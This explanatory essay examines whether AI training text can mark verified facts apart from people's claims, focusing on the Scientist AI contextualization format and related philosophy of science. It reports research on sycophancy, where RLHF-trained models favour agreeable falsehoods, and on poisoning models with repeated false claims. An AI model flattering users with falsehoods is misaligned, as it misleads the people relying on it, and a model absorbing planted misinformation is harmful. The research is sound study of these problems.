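# Separating verified fact from opinion in AI training data, and whether it can be done without human bias

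## Why language models repeat claims without knowing whether they are true

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns these probabilities from an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web, in which textbook facts, honest mistakes, opinions, jokes and lies all look alike. Some researchers want to rewrite or label that text so that a model can learn which statements are well established and which are only someone's claims. The most developed plan is Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the research organisation LawZero for a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training text would record most human writing as things that particular people said, and would use a separate written form for statements about the world itself.

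In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine that text saying "the Earth is flat" floods the internet. A model trained on this text would claim that the Earth is flat unless its developers corrected it afterwards, and each additional copy of the claim would make the correction harder.

### What pretraining rewards

The reason is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

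Suppose that in the flooded corpus 900 of every 1,000 sentences beginning "The Earth is" go on with "flat" and the other 100 with "round". If the model gives "flat" the probability p and "round" the remainder, its average penalty is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest at p = 0.9, where it is about 0.33. A model that matched the astronomers' view by giving "flat" a probability of 1 percent would have a loss of about 4.15, because the formula doesn't take the planet's actual shape into account.

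Real models have more than three words of context. "Round" may be the better guess after the opening of an astronomy lecture, even in the flooded corpus, and "flat" is the better guess on a flat-Earth forum, even in a clean corpus, so pretraining rewards learning who tends to write what. If false claims tend to appear on the same pages, a model can lower its penalty by tracking whether a page is reliable, and so learn about truth indirectly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports this with news articles in which annotators had marked event mentions as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is fairly weak because labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which is different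 from whether its author got something wrong.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favor the truth when right and wrong answers are equally common. Small models were trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50 percent. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct solution 59 percent, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared at every size, and the correct solution received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. Correct solutions did have an advantage over one false rule that was constructed differently,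 and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. These are tiny models and the subject is algebra, but flat-Earth writing looks much more like the consistent rule than like random errors, since flat-Earth writers all contradict astronomers in the same way.

Larger models learn something like a sense of truth, but it is unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining snapshots from two openly released model families. They gave each snapshot examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then had it judge surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. From one snapshot to another, the models' answers switched between matching what is true and matching what sounds true, and they did not steadily improve with more training.

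In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models then favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. The effect was weaker when the fact mattered only indirectly. In a guessing game based on the models' yes-or-no answers, the false capital won only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of rounds.

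Their other case used real posts. In January 2020, Facebook users claimed that police in the Australian state of New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during the bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 passages of the false story, a model presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, although most of the questions did not mention arson. It did so in 3 of 36 answers when trained on corrected versions of the same posts, and in 1 when trained on neutral text. Efforts to separate fact from opinion in training data assume that changing the text will change the model's answers, as it did here.

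Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would produce errors even from an error-free corpus, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Labelling the training data as fact or opinion will not prevent these errors. A model can avoid them only by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give no credit for that answer.

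### TruthfulQA and what later training changed

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the classic demonstration that language models repeat popular errors. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories, were written to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely because the training text makes them likely. These differ from ordinary mistakes, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14812. A better model of the same text would make that kind of mistake less often, but it can be more prone to imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that you can't see anything.

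The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, while a human participant with internet access was truthful on 94 percent. The scoring was generous because it counted answers such as "No comment" as truthful. Only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

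The test was partly biased against GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues tried out questions on it and discarded those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without that filter. But another model family, which they had not used for filtering, also did worse as its models got larger. When they changed one to three words in each question so that it no longer touched a misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the imitation explanation holds up fairly well. The answer key also has a weakness, one that matters for every dataset of truth labels. The three researchers wrote all the questions and judged the answers themselves. Two outside checkers disagreed with them on 6 to 7 percent of the items, although Lin and colleagues suspected that some of those disagreements were the checkers' mistakes.

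The results from 2021 no longer describe current models. Developers now train models further after pretraining, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that a version of GPT-3 trained this way gave true and informative answers about twice as often as the original. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that after pretraining alone, GPT-4 was only slightly better on these questions than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and that the large gain came after RLHF.

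In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice form of the test without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators replaced that form with a two-option version (*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*) and found that models scored much as before, so the loophole had probably not inflated past results by much. The best model they tested scored close to human level. Larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones, apparently even before any training beyond pretraining. Pretrained models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, though. This suggests that a chat model gets much of what it needs to answer correctly from pretraining, and that later training changes which answer it gives.

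### What people say, what raters like, what the evidence supports

Correcting models through human preferences creates another problem, because people do not always prefer the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that corrected the user with well-written answers that agreed. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose the agreeable falsehood. A model's tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases it when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers a model can already produce.

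Human feedback puts some pressure on models to flatter, but the pressure is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was the right thing to do.

Someone who asks a model about the shape of the Earth might get one of three kinds of answer. A model fresh from pretraining gives what a person would be likely to write at that point, which is often "flat" in a corpus flooded with that claim. A model trained on ratings gives what raters tend to like, which may be a tactful evasion if the user has just said they believe the Earth is flat. The third kind, presumably the one the user wanted, is a judgement of what all the available evidence supports, including the evidence about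 why so many people are posting the same sentence. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, draws much the same contrast.

The probability that a claim is true can be hard to tell apart from the probability that its words appear in a text. The two coincide in ordinary cases, and a language model does produce probabilities, though they are probabilities of words. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030." The desired number is the chance of rain, say 0.05, but an ordinary language model directly computes the chance that this string of words comes next in a text.

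### Hidden truth values and how to estimate them

When somebody posts "the Earth is flat", the fact that they wrote it is an observation, which anyone can confirm by looking at the post. A system that has only the posts cannot observe whether the Earth is flat, and has to infer it from what it can observe. In probability theory, such a quantity is called a latent variable.

The probability of a statement before a given piece of evidence arrives is its prior. Take a reader who knows no astronomy and gives the flat Earth a prior of 1 in 1,000. The probability after the evidence is the posterior, and Bayes' rule says how to get it:

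posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the Earth is flat ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a reader gives "the Earth is flat" a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and thinks a stranger is twice as likely to post it if it is true. One post raises the probability to about 2 in 1,000. Posts from ten strangers who each looked into the matter independently would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to about one half. But if all the posts copy a single campaign that would have run whatever the planet's shape, they are equally likely either way, and even ten thousand of them leave the probability at 1 in 1,000. Pretraining works differently, because it penalizes the model for failing to predict each extra copy.

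Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gives a 30 percent chance. In a city where it rains three days in ten, she could be calibrated by saying "30 percent" every day, so calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Pretrained models can be surprisingly well calibrated. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the pretrained model's confidence in its answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often they were right, but that the match was considerably worse after further training. Exam questions are an easy case, though, because writers mostly agree on the answers.

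### Two aims, and the work they require

People who want to separate fact from opinion in training text want to keep a claim from gaining credit simply by being common. They also want to be able to ask a model what it takes to be true, and not get a prediction of what somebody would say. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tie this second aim to how the question is written. If the training text has always kept statements about the world apart from reports of what people said, a user can write a question in the form used for statements about the world. They acknowledge that they are assuming a model would respect the difference on subjects where it has seen hardly any verified facts, and that this assumption needs to be tested.

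The first step is to decide which statements can be marked as verified fact. People or programs must then label real statements and check claims against evidence. Because most claims will never be checked individually, they must also estimate how much to trust each source. Developers then train a model on the labelled text. In a more ambitious version, they also train it to explain why people make the claims they do, where one possible reason is that the claim is true. The next step is to test whether the model keeps facts and claims separate, and to look for biases passed on by the labellers. The remaining question is who should have the authority to decide what counts as true.

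## Deciding what may be marked as verified fact

Suppose a web crawl collects five sentences: "Hello!", "Red is the best color", "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", "Global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035" and "1241 × 123 = 152,643". Anyone marking verified facts in a training corpus needs labels that work for all five.

The simplest labels are "true" and "false". They work for the multiplication, which is correct, and for the sentence about the Earth from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which is false in the sense the Society intends. But "Hello!" makes no claim, and nobody can check the forecast yet. A third label, "unknown", would group these two together, although only the forecast makes a claim. These labels also don't record when and where a statement was made. "It is raining", for example, was probably true where and when somebody typed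 it.

Many schools also teach "fact" and "opinion" as opposites, but a sentence can be both, because the first word is about the world and the second is about somebody's mind. The philosopher Justin McBrayer, in *Why Our Children Don't Think There Are Moral Facts* (2015), described a sign in his son's second-grade classroom that defined a fact as something true that people can test or prove, and an opinion as what someone thinks, feels or believes. He asked his son about the sentence "George Washington was the first president". By the sign's definitions it was an opinion, because the boy believed it, and also a fact, because it was true. McBrayer also objected that the sign confused truth with proof. There may be life on other planets even if nobody can ever prove it, and people have "proved" things that turned out to be false. In training data, the label "opinion" would also group a climate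 forecast with a remark about the color red, although only the forecast will turn out right or wrong.

A probability carries more information. An assessor might give the multiplication 0.9999, the forecast 0.7 and the flat-Earth sentence 0.0001. But the number depends on the evidence the assessor had, so it goes out of date, and two careful assessors with different evidence can disagree without either making a mistake. A person or program would also have to produce billions of these numbers before training began. A model trained on them learns to reproduce the assessor's judgement, which is a drawback if the model's purpose is to estimate such probabilities itself.

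Contextualization, the method in the Scientist AI plan, avoids most of the work of deciding what to mark as verified fact. It replaces a sentence that may be false with one stating who said it, which is true even if the original sentence is false.

### The contextualization format

Bengio and colleagues divide records into factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a statement with a proof. A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, venue and time, and may also note that the utterance makes a claim about the world. A dataset is contextualized when the written form of every record marks it as exactly one of the two types. The predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, trains only on contextualized data. Any record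 that does not clearly fit one of the three kinds of fact becomes a communication act by default.

Here is how the five sentences come out, with invented names and dates where the original has none.

| Sentence | Record in the dataset | Claim left for the model to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | Communication act: marta_k wrote "Hello!" on a gardening forum on 4 May 2024. | None |
| "Red is the best color" | Communication act: marta_k wrote "Red is the best color" on the same forum on 5 May 2024. | None, if it only expresses a preference |
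| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" | Communication act: the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated this in 2025. | Whether the Earth is doing so |
| "Global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035" | Communication act: J. Ortiz claimed this in a newspaper column on 12 January 2026. | Whether they will |
| "1241 × 123 = 152,643" | Factual observation: the output of an executed computation. | None |

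A wrong answer can enter the dataset too. GPT-3 once gave 14812 for the same multiplication, and it is perfectly true that it did.

Bengio and colleagues use the same written form, which they call factual syntax, for facts, users' questions, and hypotheses that nobody has observed to be true. A sentence in this form counts as certified fact only if it appears in the dataset as an observation.

Contested claims also become more useful in this format. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an engineering report that uses Newton's laws to calculate a satellite's path. The path may or may not need corrections from relativity, but the record that the team used Newton's laws is true either way. If the satellite turns up in the wrong place, that record helps to explain why.

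Converting sentences by hand shows some places where a program could go wrong. For the sentence about red, Bengio and colleagues offer "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" as one rewriting, valid in the sense that it is either true or false. But they also hold that nobody can directly observe an agent's thoughts, beliefs or intentions, and a preference seems to belong with these. People sometimes praise a color just to be polite. Only the rewriting that quotes the words can safely serve as a record, and it is the one Bengio and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper.

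The attribution can also be wrong. Web pages credit Einstein with many remarks he never made, so "Einstein said X" may be false even when a page reports it. A more careful record would be that on a certain date, a certain page credited these words to Einstein.

The format is recent, and its vocabulary has changed. Slides from October 2025, *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), used the term "truthified data" and contrasted verified facts, written "X is true", with opinions, written "someone wrote X". Bengio's talk the following month, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, presented a "truthification pipeline" that turns all text, including false text, into true statements. By 2026 the name was contextualization, and "communication act" had replaced "opinion". The new term is better because a chemist's correct report of a boiling point is a communication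 act but not an opinion.

In the talk, Bengio also said that the source of the data determines whether a sentence is marked as verified fact or as something somebody said. Proven theorems count as verified fact, while tweets and "even claims in a scientific paper" count as things people said. Sorting by source is far easier to automate than judging truth, because a program only has to recognise that a line came from a proof checker or a weather station and can treat nearly everything else as a claim.

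### Two well-known facts that break the rule

Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, but under the definition just before the example, it ought to be a hypothesis with a probability very close to 1. Astronomers inferred the Earth's motion, using a theory of mechanics, rather than measuring it directly. They relied on related measurements, such as the tiny yearly shift in a nearby star's apparent position that Friedrich Bessel published in 1838. Mathematicians can't prove that the Earth orbits the Sun either, and any computation that outputs it has to assume some physics first.

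LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, and here the strict rule excludes even more. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. The smoking histories are communication acts, because interviewers got them by asking the patients. The arithmetic on those answers can count as an executed computation, and it shows that the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. The causal claim is a conclusion from this study and many later ones. The statistician Ronald Fisher disputed it for years, arguing that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Fisher was wrong, but researchers established the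 claim by weighing competing explanations, and the design assigns that job to the model.

Other passages conflict on whether scientific claims can be marked as verified fact. Bengio and colleagues say that communicated scientific theories enter as communication acts, so the system need not accept the current consensus. They also say that the pipeline's designers may assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. LawZero at one point describes factual statements as derivable from scientific laws, among other sources, which would admit a great many statements, but then repeats the strict list of three. The examples may only illustrate factual syntax. That might explain the smoking sentence, since hypotheses use the same syntax, but the paper explicitly lists the Earth's orbit among verified facts.

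For these two sentences the inconsistency is nearly harmless, because a good model would become almost certain of both. The designers' discretion matters more for somewhat less certain claims. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer in humans and red meat as a probable cause. A designer could certify the first claim, both or neither. Read strictly, the definition would certify neither, and it gives no other guidance. There is also no program whose behaviour could settle the matter, because Bengio and colleagues specify only requirements for contextualization, without a completed algorithm, and leave its validation to future work. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker Nvidia for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale.

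### Facts that nearly everyone accepts

An early version may use a looser test. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that language models could list verified facts with a bit of human oversight, starting with claims that 99.9 percent of people would accept. Bengio answered "that's exactly the plan", but he was responding to a longer sketch and may not have meant to endorse the 99.9 percent figure. He also said that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a scrappy first system.

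Agreement is different from verification. If the test is agreement among the general public, it would exclude "The Earth orbits the Sun". The US National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reported that about a quarter of Americans in a 2012 survey got that question wrong. If the test is agreement among experts, the list may include their shared mistakes. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, and biologists accepted the number for three decades. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published the correct count, 46, in 1956. A list of accepted facts compiled in 1950 would have included the wrong number. Recording the claim as "Painter reported in 1923 that human cells contain 48 chromosomes" would have avoided the error.

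Painter's count of 48 is a problem for the strict rule too, because he made it by looking through a microscope. The rule would have certified the number if it was a direct measurement. It could instead be classed as a communication act because it was a claim in a scientific paper, but then so could almost every measurement, since most reach a text corpus in a document that somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues want to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements among the facts, so their pipeline needs a way to tell an instrument's output from an author's report of one. Requiring replication would be sensible, but it would not have excluded Painter's number, because other biologists also counted 48 through their own microscopes.

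A short list of things nearly everyone accepts may still be a reasonable way to begin. It takes little work to compile and most of it will be true, but it can't support a guarantee that depends on every certified record being true. Even a list of only true statements can mislead through what it leaves out.

### Contested and moral claims

Some sentences may contain nothing to verify. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Non-cognitivists say it can't, because moral sentences express attitudes or something similar rather than describe anything. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, roughly two in ten leaned towards this view and seven in ten against it. One might object that a scheme for separating facts from everything else has to take a side in this dispute.

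Bengio and colleagues reply that people who disagree about torture can still all accept that the sentence "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false, and this sentence is what goes into the dataset. They add that their argument for accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value. If moral claims do have one, Scientist AI, like human scientists, is not guaranteed to converge on it.

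The reply works for the record, but less well for what the model does next. A communication act may carry a note that it states a claim, and whenever it does state one, the design requires the model to consider, in factual syntax, whether the claim is true. So somebody has to decide whether "torture is wrong" counts as a claim. If it does, the model must give a probability that torture is wrong, which presupposes that there is a fact about whether it is. If it doesn't, the model treats the sentence like "Hello!", which is roughly what a non-cognitivist would recommend. The design's variables can only be true or false, so the model cannot answer "neither". Bengio and colleagues have already made this choice for "Red is the best color", where few people will object.

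Many ordinary sentences describe and evaluate at once. Hilary Putnam's example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), was the word "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was exceptionally cruel, and that his cruelty provoked rebellions, both explains events and condemns the king. Philosophers such as R. M. Hare had tried to divide words like this into a description and an attitude, so that "cruel" would mean something like "causing deep suffering" with disapproval added. Putnam answered that surgeons before the introduction of ether caused terrible pain without being cruel, and that a person can be very cruel without causing any visible pain. To tell what counts as cruel, one already has to understand what is bad about cruelty. Putnam accepted that the distinction between facts and values is useful for some purposes, but he denied that every sentence falls on one side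 of it.

The default rule easily covers "the historian wrote that the king was cruel", because that sentence describes a communication act. If a user later asks the model whether the king was cruel, the question is factual in form but still calls for an evaluation, because the answer depends on some standard of cruelty, presumably the one that best fits how the sources use the word.

Putnam also argued that science relies on values of its own, such as simplicity and coherence. In 1922 Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity that agreed with Einstein's on the familiar observations. Physicists preferred Einstein's, and according to Putnam it took about fifty years for anyone to think of an observation that would decide between the two. Scientist AI needs a preference of this kind too. Bengio and colleagues want its starting probabilities to be broad and neutral, and they suggest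 favouring theories with shorter descriptions. Most scientists would approve of that preference, but it doesn't come from the data. Fornasiere and colleagues concede part of the point. They write that human interests rightly shape human science, and that they do not want scientists to aspire to the extreme objectivity they want for the machine.

### Protocol sentences and the trouble with certainty

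The idea of replacing a claim with a dated report of who made it comes from the early 1930s. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to ground knowledge in experience, was debating the form of protocol sentences, its name for the most basic reports of experience. Otto Neurath's *Protocol Sentences* (1932) gives roughly this example: Otto's protocol at 3:17: [at 3:16 Otto said to himself: (at 3:15 there was a table in the room, which Otto perceived)]. The speaker's name and the times are parts of the sentence. A communication act keeps only the outermost layer, Otto's report at 3:17, and leaves the model to infer the thought, the perception and the table.

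Rudolf Carnap had argued shortly before that protocol sentences need no justification and that the rest of science rests on them. Neurath objected that no sentence deserves this exemption. Otto may have been lying or hallucinating, and scientists are free to reject a protocol that conflicts with everything else they accept. He compared them to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. Carnap conceded much of this in *On Protocol Sentences* (1932), where he treated the choice of basic sentences as a decision about language that people could make in more than one way.

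Moritz Schlick thought this went much too far. If sentences only have to agree with other sentences to be true, he wrote in *On the Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), then a fairy tale without contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. He looked for certainty in momentary observations such as "here now blue". But he admitted that these observations are no longer certain once written down, because "here" and "now" lose their meaning on paper.

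A training dataset contains only what somebody or something has written down, so Schlick's kind of certainty can't help. His complaint about fairy tales still applies, though. A corpus of only communication acts would fit any story that explained why people said what they said, including one in which they were all mistaken. Measurements and proofs rule out many of these stories, which is a good reason to include some certified facts, even if they make up a tiny share of the data.

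Neurath's objection is more serious for Scientist AI because of how the mathematics treats a certified fact. The target of training is the posterior given the whole dataset, which Bengio and colleagues define as a sequence of statements observed to be true. Once a calculation takes a statement as given, the probability of that statement is 1:

P(E | E and any other evidence) = 1

Once a statement is marked as verified fact, no later evidence can lower its probability. Suppose a pipeline had certified "human cells contain 48 chromosomes" in 1950 and "human cells contain 46 chromosomes" in 1956. The training target would then give all of its probability to worlds in which both sentences are true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors. They recommend data-quality checks that flag suspicious observations, and more cautious answers from the system where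 safety depends on them. Neurath held that any statement can be discarded, and developers can likewise delete a bad record and retrain the model.

The difficulty remains even with careful measurement, because it takes some theory to say what an instrument has measured. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Pierre Duhem described a laboratory visitor who sees a physicist watching an iron bar swing while a mirror on it throws a band of light onto a scale. When asked what he is doing, the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), arguing that if Johannes Kepler watched the dawn with Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun circles the Earth, the two men would in an important sense not see the same thing.

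The accelerometer in a phone lying on a table reads about 9.8 m/s² upward. This direct measurement sounds like the Flat Earth Society's sentence that the Earth is accelerating upward. The Society takes the ground to be a disc that is speeding upward through space. Physicists since Einstein say that the ground is pushing the phone out of free fall, which happens everywhere on the surface of a round planet that isn't expanding. Both sides can accept "the sensor read 9.8 m/s² upward at noon", but "the Earth is accelerating upward" could mean either account.

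The same is true of more ordinary measurements. One of LawZero's examples of a factual statement is that the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F. Somebody had to choose which weather stations represent Zagreb, and a station in the middle of a city usually reads warmer than one in a park. Somebody also had to decide how to fill gaps and how to average. A more cautious record would name the station, the instrument and the method of calculation. It would then be much like a communication act, but attributed to a thermometer rather than a person.

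### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

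Certifying a sentence as a verified fact is a decision of the same kind. Suppose that certifying a falsehood does 9 units of harm, that failing to certify a truth does 1 unit, and that correct decisions do none. If the sentence has probability p of being true, the expected costs are

certify: 9 × (1 − p)

do not certify: 1 × p

If certifying a false sentence is nine times as harmful as failing to certify a true one, certifying has the lower expected harm when 9(1 − p) is less than p, where p is the probability that the sentence is true. This means p must be above 0.9. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false certification divided by the sum of the two harms. Equal harms give a threshold of 0.5, and a ratio of 999 to 1 gives 0.999. Evidence about the sentence itself cannot determine how much weight a developer should give each kind of error.

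The calculation gives some support to the strict default of Bengio and colleagues. Their scheme keeps a true statement it fails to certify as something somebody said, so the model may still work out that it is true, whereas a scheme that discards uncertified statements loses it. If this reduces the harm from a missed truth from 1 to 0.01, the threshold for certification rises from 0.9 to about 0.999. But the model needs some examples to learn what factual syntax means, and if strictness leaves too few, missed truths become more harmful again. Even if each certified sentence has a 0.999 chance of being true, a million of them will include about 1,000 false ones on average, and the training target will treat those as certain too.

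Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He argued that their job is to report probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single decision to accept "this batch contains no live virus" is right for both. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 still accepts the hypothesis that the evidence supports that number. Jeffrey replied that being 97 percent confident of something doesn't involve accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey seems right, at least for someone who can report a probability without going on to accept the hypothesis.

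Scientist AI follows Jeffrey when it answers a question. The predictor gives a probability, and separate software decides whether to release it, using thresholds set by people. The people who prepare the training data can't follow him so easily, because they have to put each record in one of two forms. They must decide millions of times, as Rudner described, whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a claim, and they don't know how the model will be used.

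Heather Douglas found the same problem in laboratory data. Her main case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) was a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours in 1978, others re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990, and the three counts differed. Pathologists must classify even borderline slides. Counting doubtful cases as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as harmless could endanger people's health. A statistician who later calculates a probability from the counts, as Jeffrey recommends, relies on the pathologists' decisions.

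In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but must never replace evidence. By that standard, a developer may require a probability of 0.999 before certifying claims about medicines, because errors there can injure people, but must not certify a claim on the grounds that it would be good if everyone believed it.

Jeffrey himself later worked out how to learn from an observation without treating it as certain. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he described someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly confident, but no more than that, that it is green. If an observation changes the probability of a statement E to q, the new probability of any other statement A is

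new P(A) = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not E)

When q is 1, this is ordinary conditioning on a certain fact. When q is lower, later evidence can still correct a mistake. If biologists in 1950 had given a probability of 0.95 to the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, the odds would have been 19 to 1 in its favour. New counts that were 1,000 times as likely if the claim was false as if it was true would have reduced the odds to 0.019 to 1, or a probability of about 2 percent. If the biologists had given the claim a probability of 1, the same counts would not have changed that probability.

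A contextualized dataset has no place for a record with a q attached, since every record in it is an observation treated as true, but communication acts can serve much the same purpose. The record "Painter reported 48 chromosomes" is certain, or nearly so, and it makes 48 more probable without permanently settling the number. The model has to work out how much more probable, which depends on how often people like Painter, using microscopes like his, get such things right. When the designers certify fewer facts, the system depends more on its estimates of each source's reliability.

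## Labelling statements and checking claims

Instruments and proof checkers supply only a small part of what people know. A developer who wants more certified facts has to extract claims from ordinary writing and check them. Automatic fact-checkers usually do this in five steps. They split the text into single claims, decide which can be checked, separate factual claims from opinions, look for evidence, and give a verdict. If each step goes right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five go right for only about 77 percent of claims.

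### Splitting text and choosing what to check

One sentence can contain both fact and opinion, as in "Marie Curie, the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, discovered radium with her husband in 1898, which was a greater achievement than anything Einstein did." It makes at least four claims: that Curie was the first woman to win the prize, that she and Pierre Curie discovered radium, that they did so in 1898, and that this was a greater achievement than any of Einstein's. The historical claims are true and easy to look up, while the comparison with Einstein depends on what one values in science. A single label for the whole sentence would either present the comparison as verified fact or discard the historical claims as opinion. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accused professional fact-checkers of making this mistake by rating statements that contain several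 facts as though they contained one.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and scored each biography by the share of them that Wikipedia supported. Many later systems work the same way. But the score depends on how finely the text is split. "The Curies discovered radium in 1899" is one false claim, but splitting it into "the Curies discovered radium" and "the discovery took place in 1899" gives one true claim and one false one.

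Splitting a text into claims can also change what a sentence means. "She won another in 1911" is useless on its own, so the program has to put back the name and the prize. A careless program may extract "the drug halves deaths" from "if the trial was sound, the drug halves deaths". It may also drop the Society from "the Flat Earth Society maintains that the Earth is accelerating upward", which turns a true report into a false claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, built a splitter that leaves a sentence out when the context doesn't make its meaning clear. They found that 99 percent of the claims it extracted followed from the original sentence. But such a claim can still mislead if it loses a qualification made in the previous sentence of the text.

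Newsrooms use several criteria to choose what to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists those of PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates politicians' statements. Its staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, sounds wrong or misleading, matters, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. Only the first criterion concerns whether a statement can be checked. The others exist because PolitiFact has a small staff, and they would exclude nearly everything in a pretraining corpus, including easily checked facts such as a hotel's check-in time or the boiling point of acetone.

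Even the question about verifiable facts is hard to apply consistently. Uscinski and Butler objected that fact-checkers had rated predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events could happen. A forecast stays a hypothesis under contextualization, so a labeller can leave it alone.

### Sorting fact from opinion

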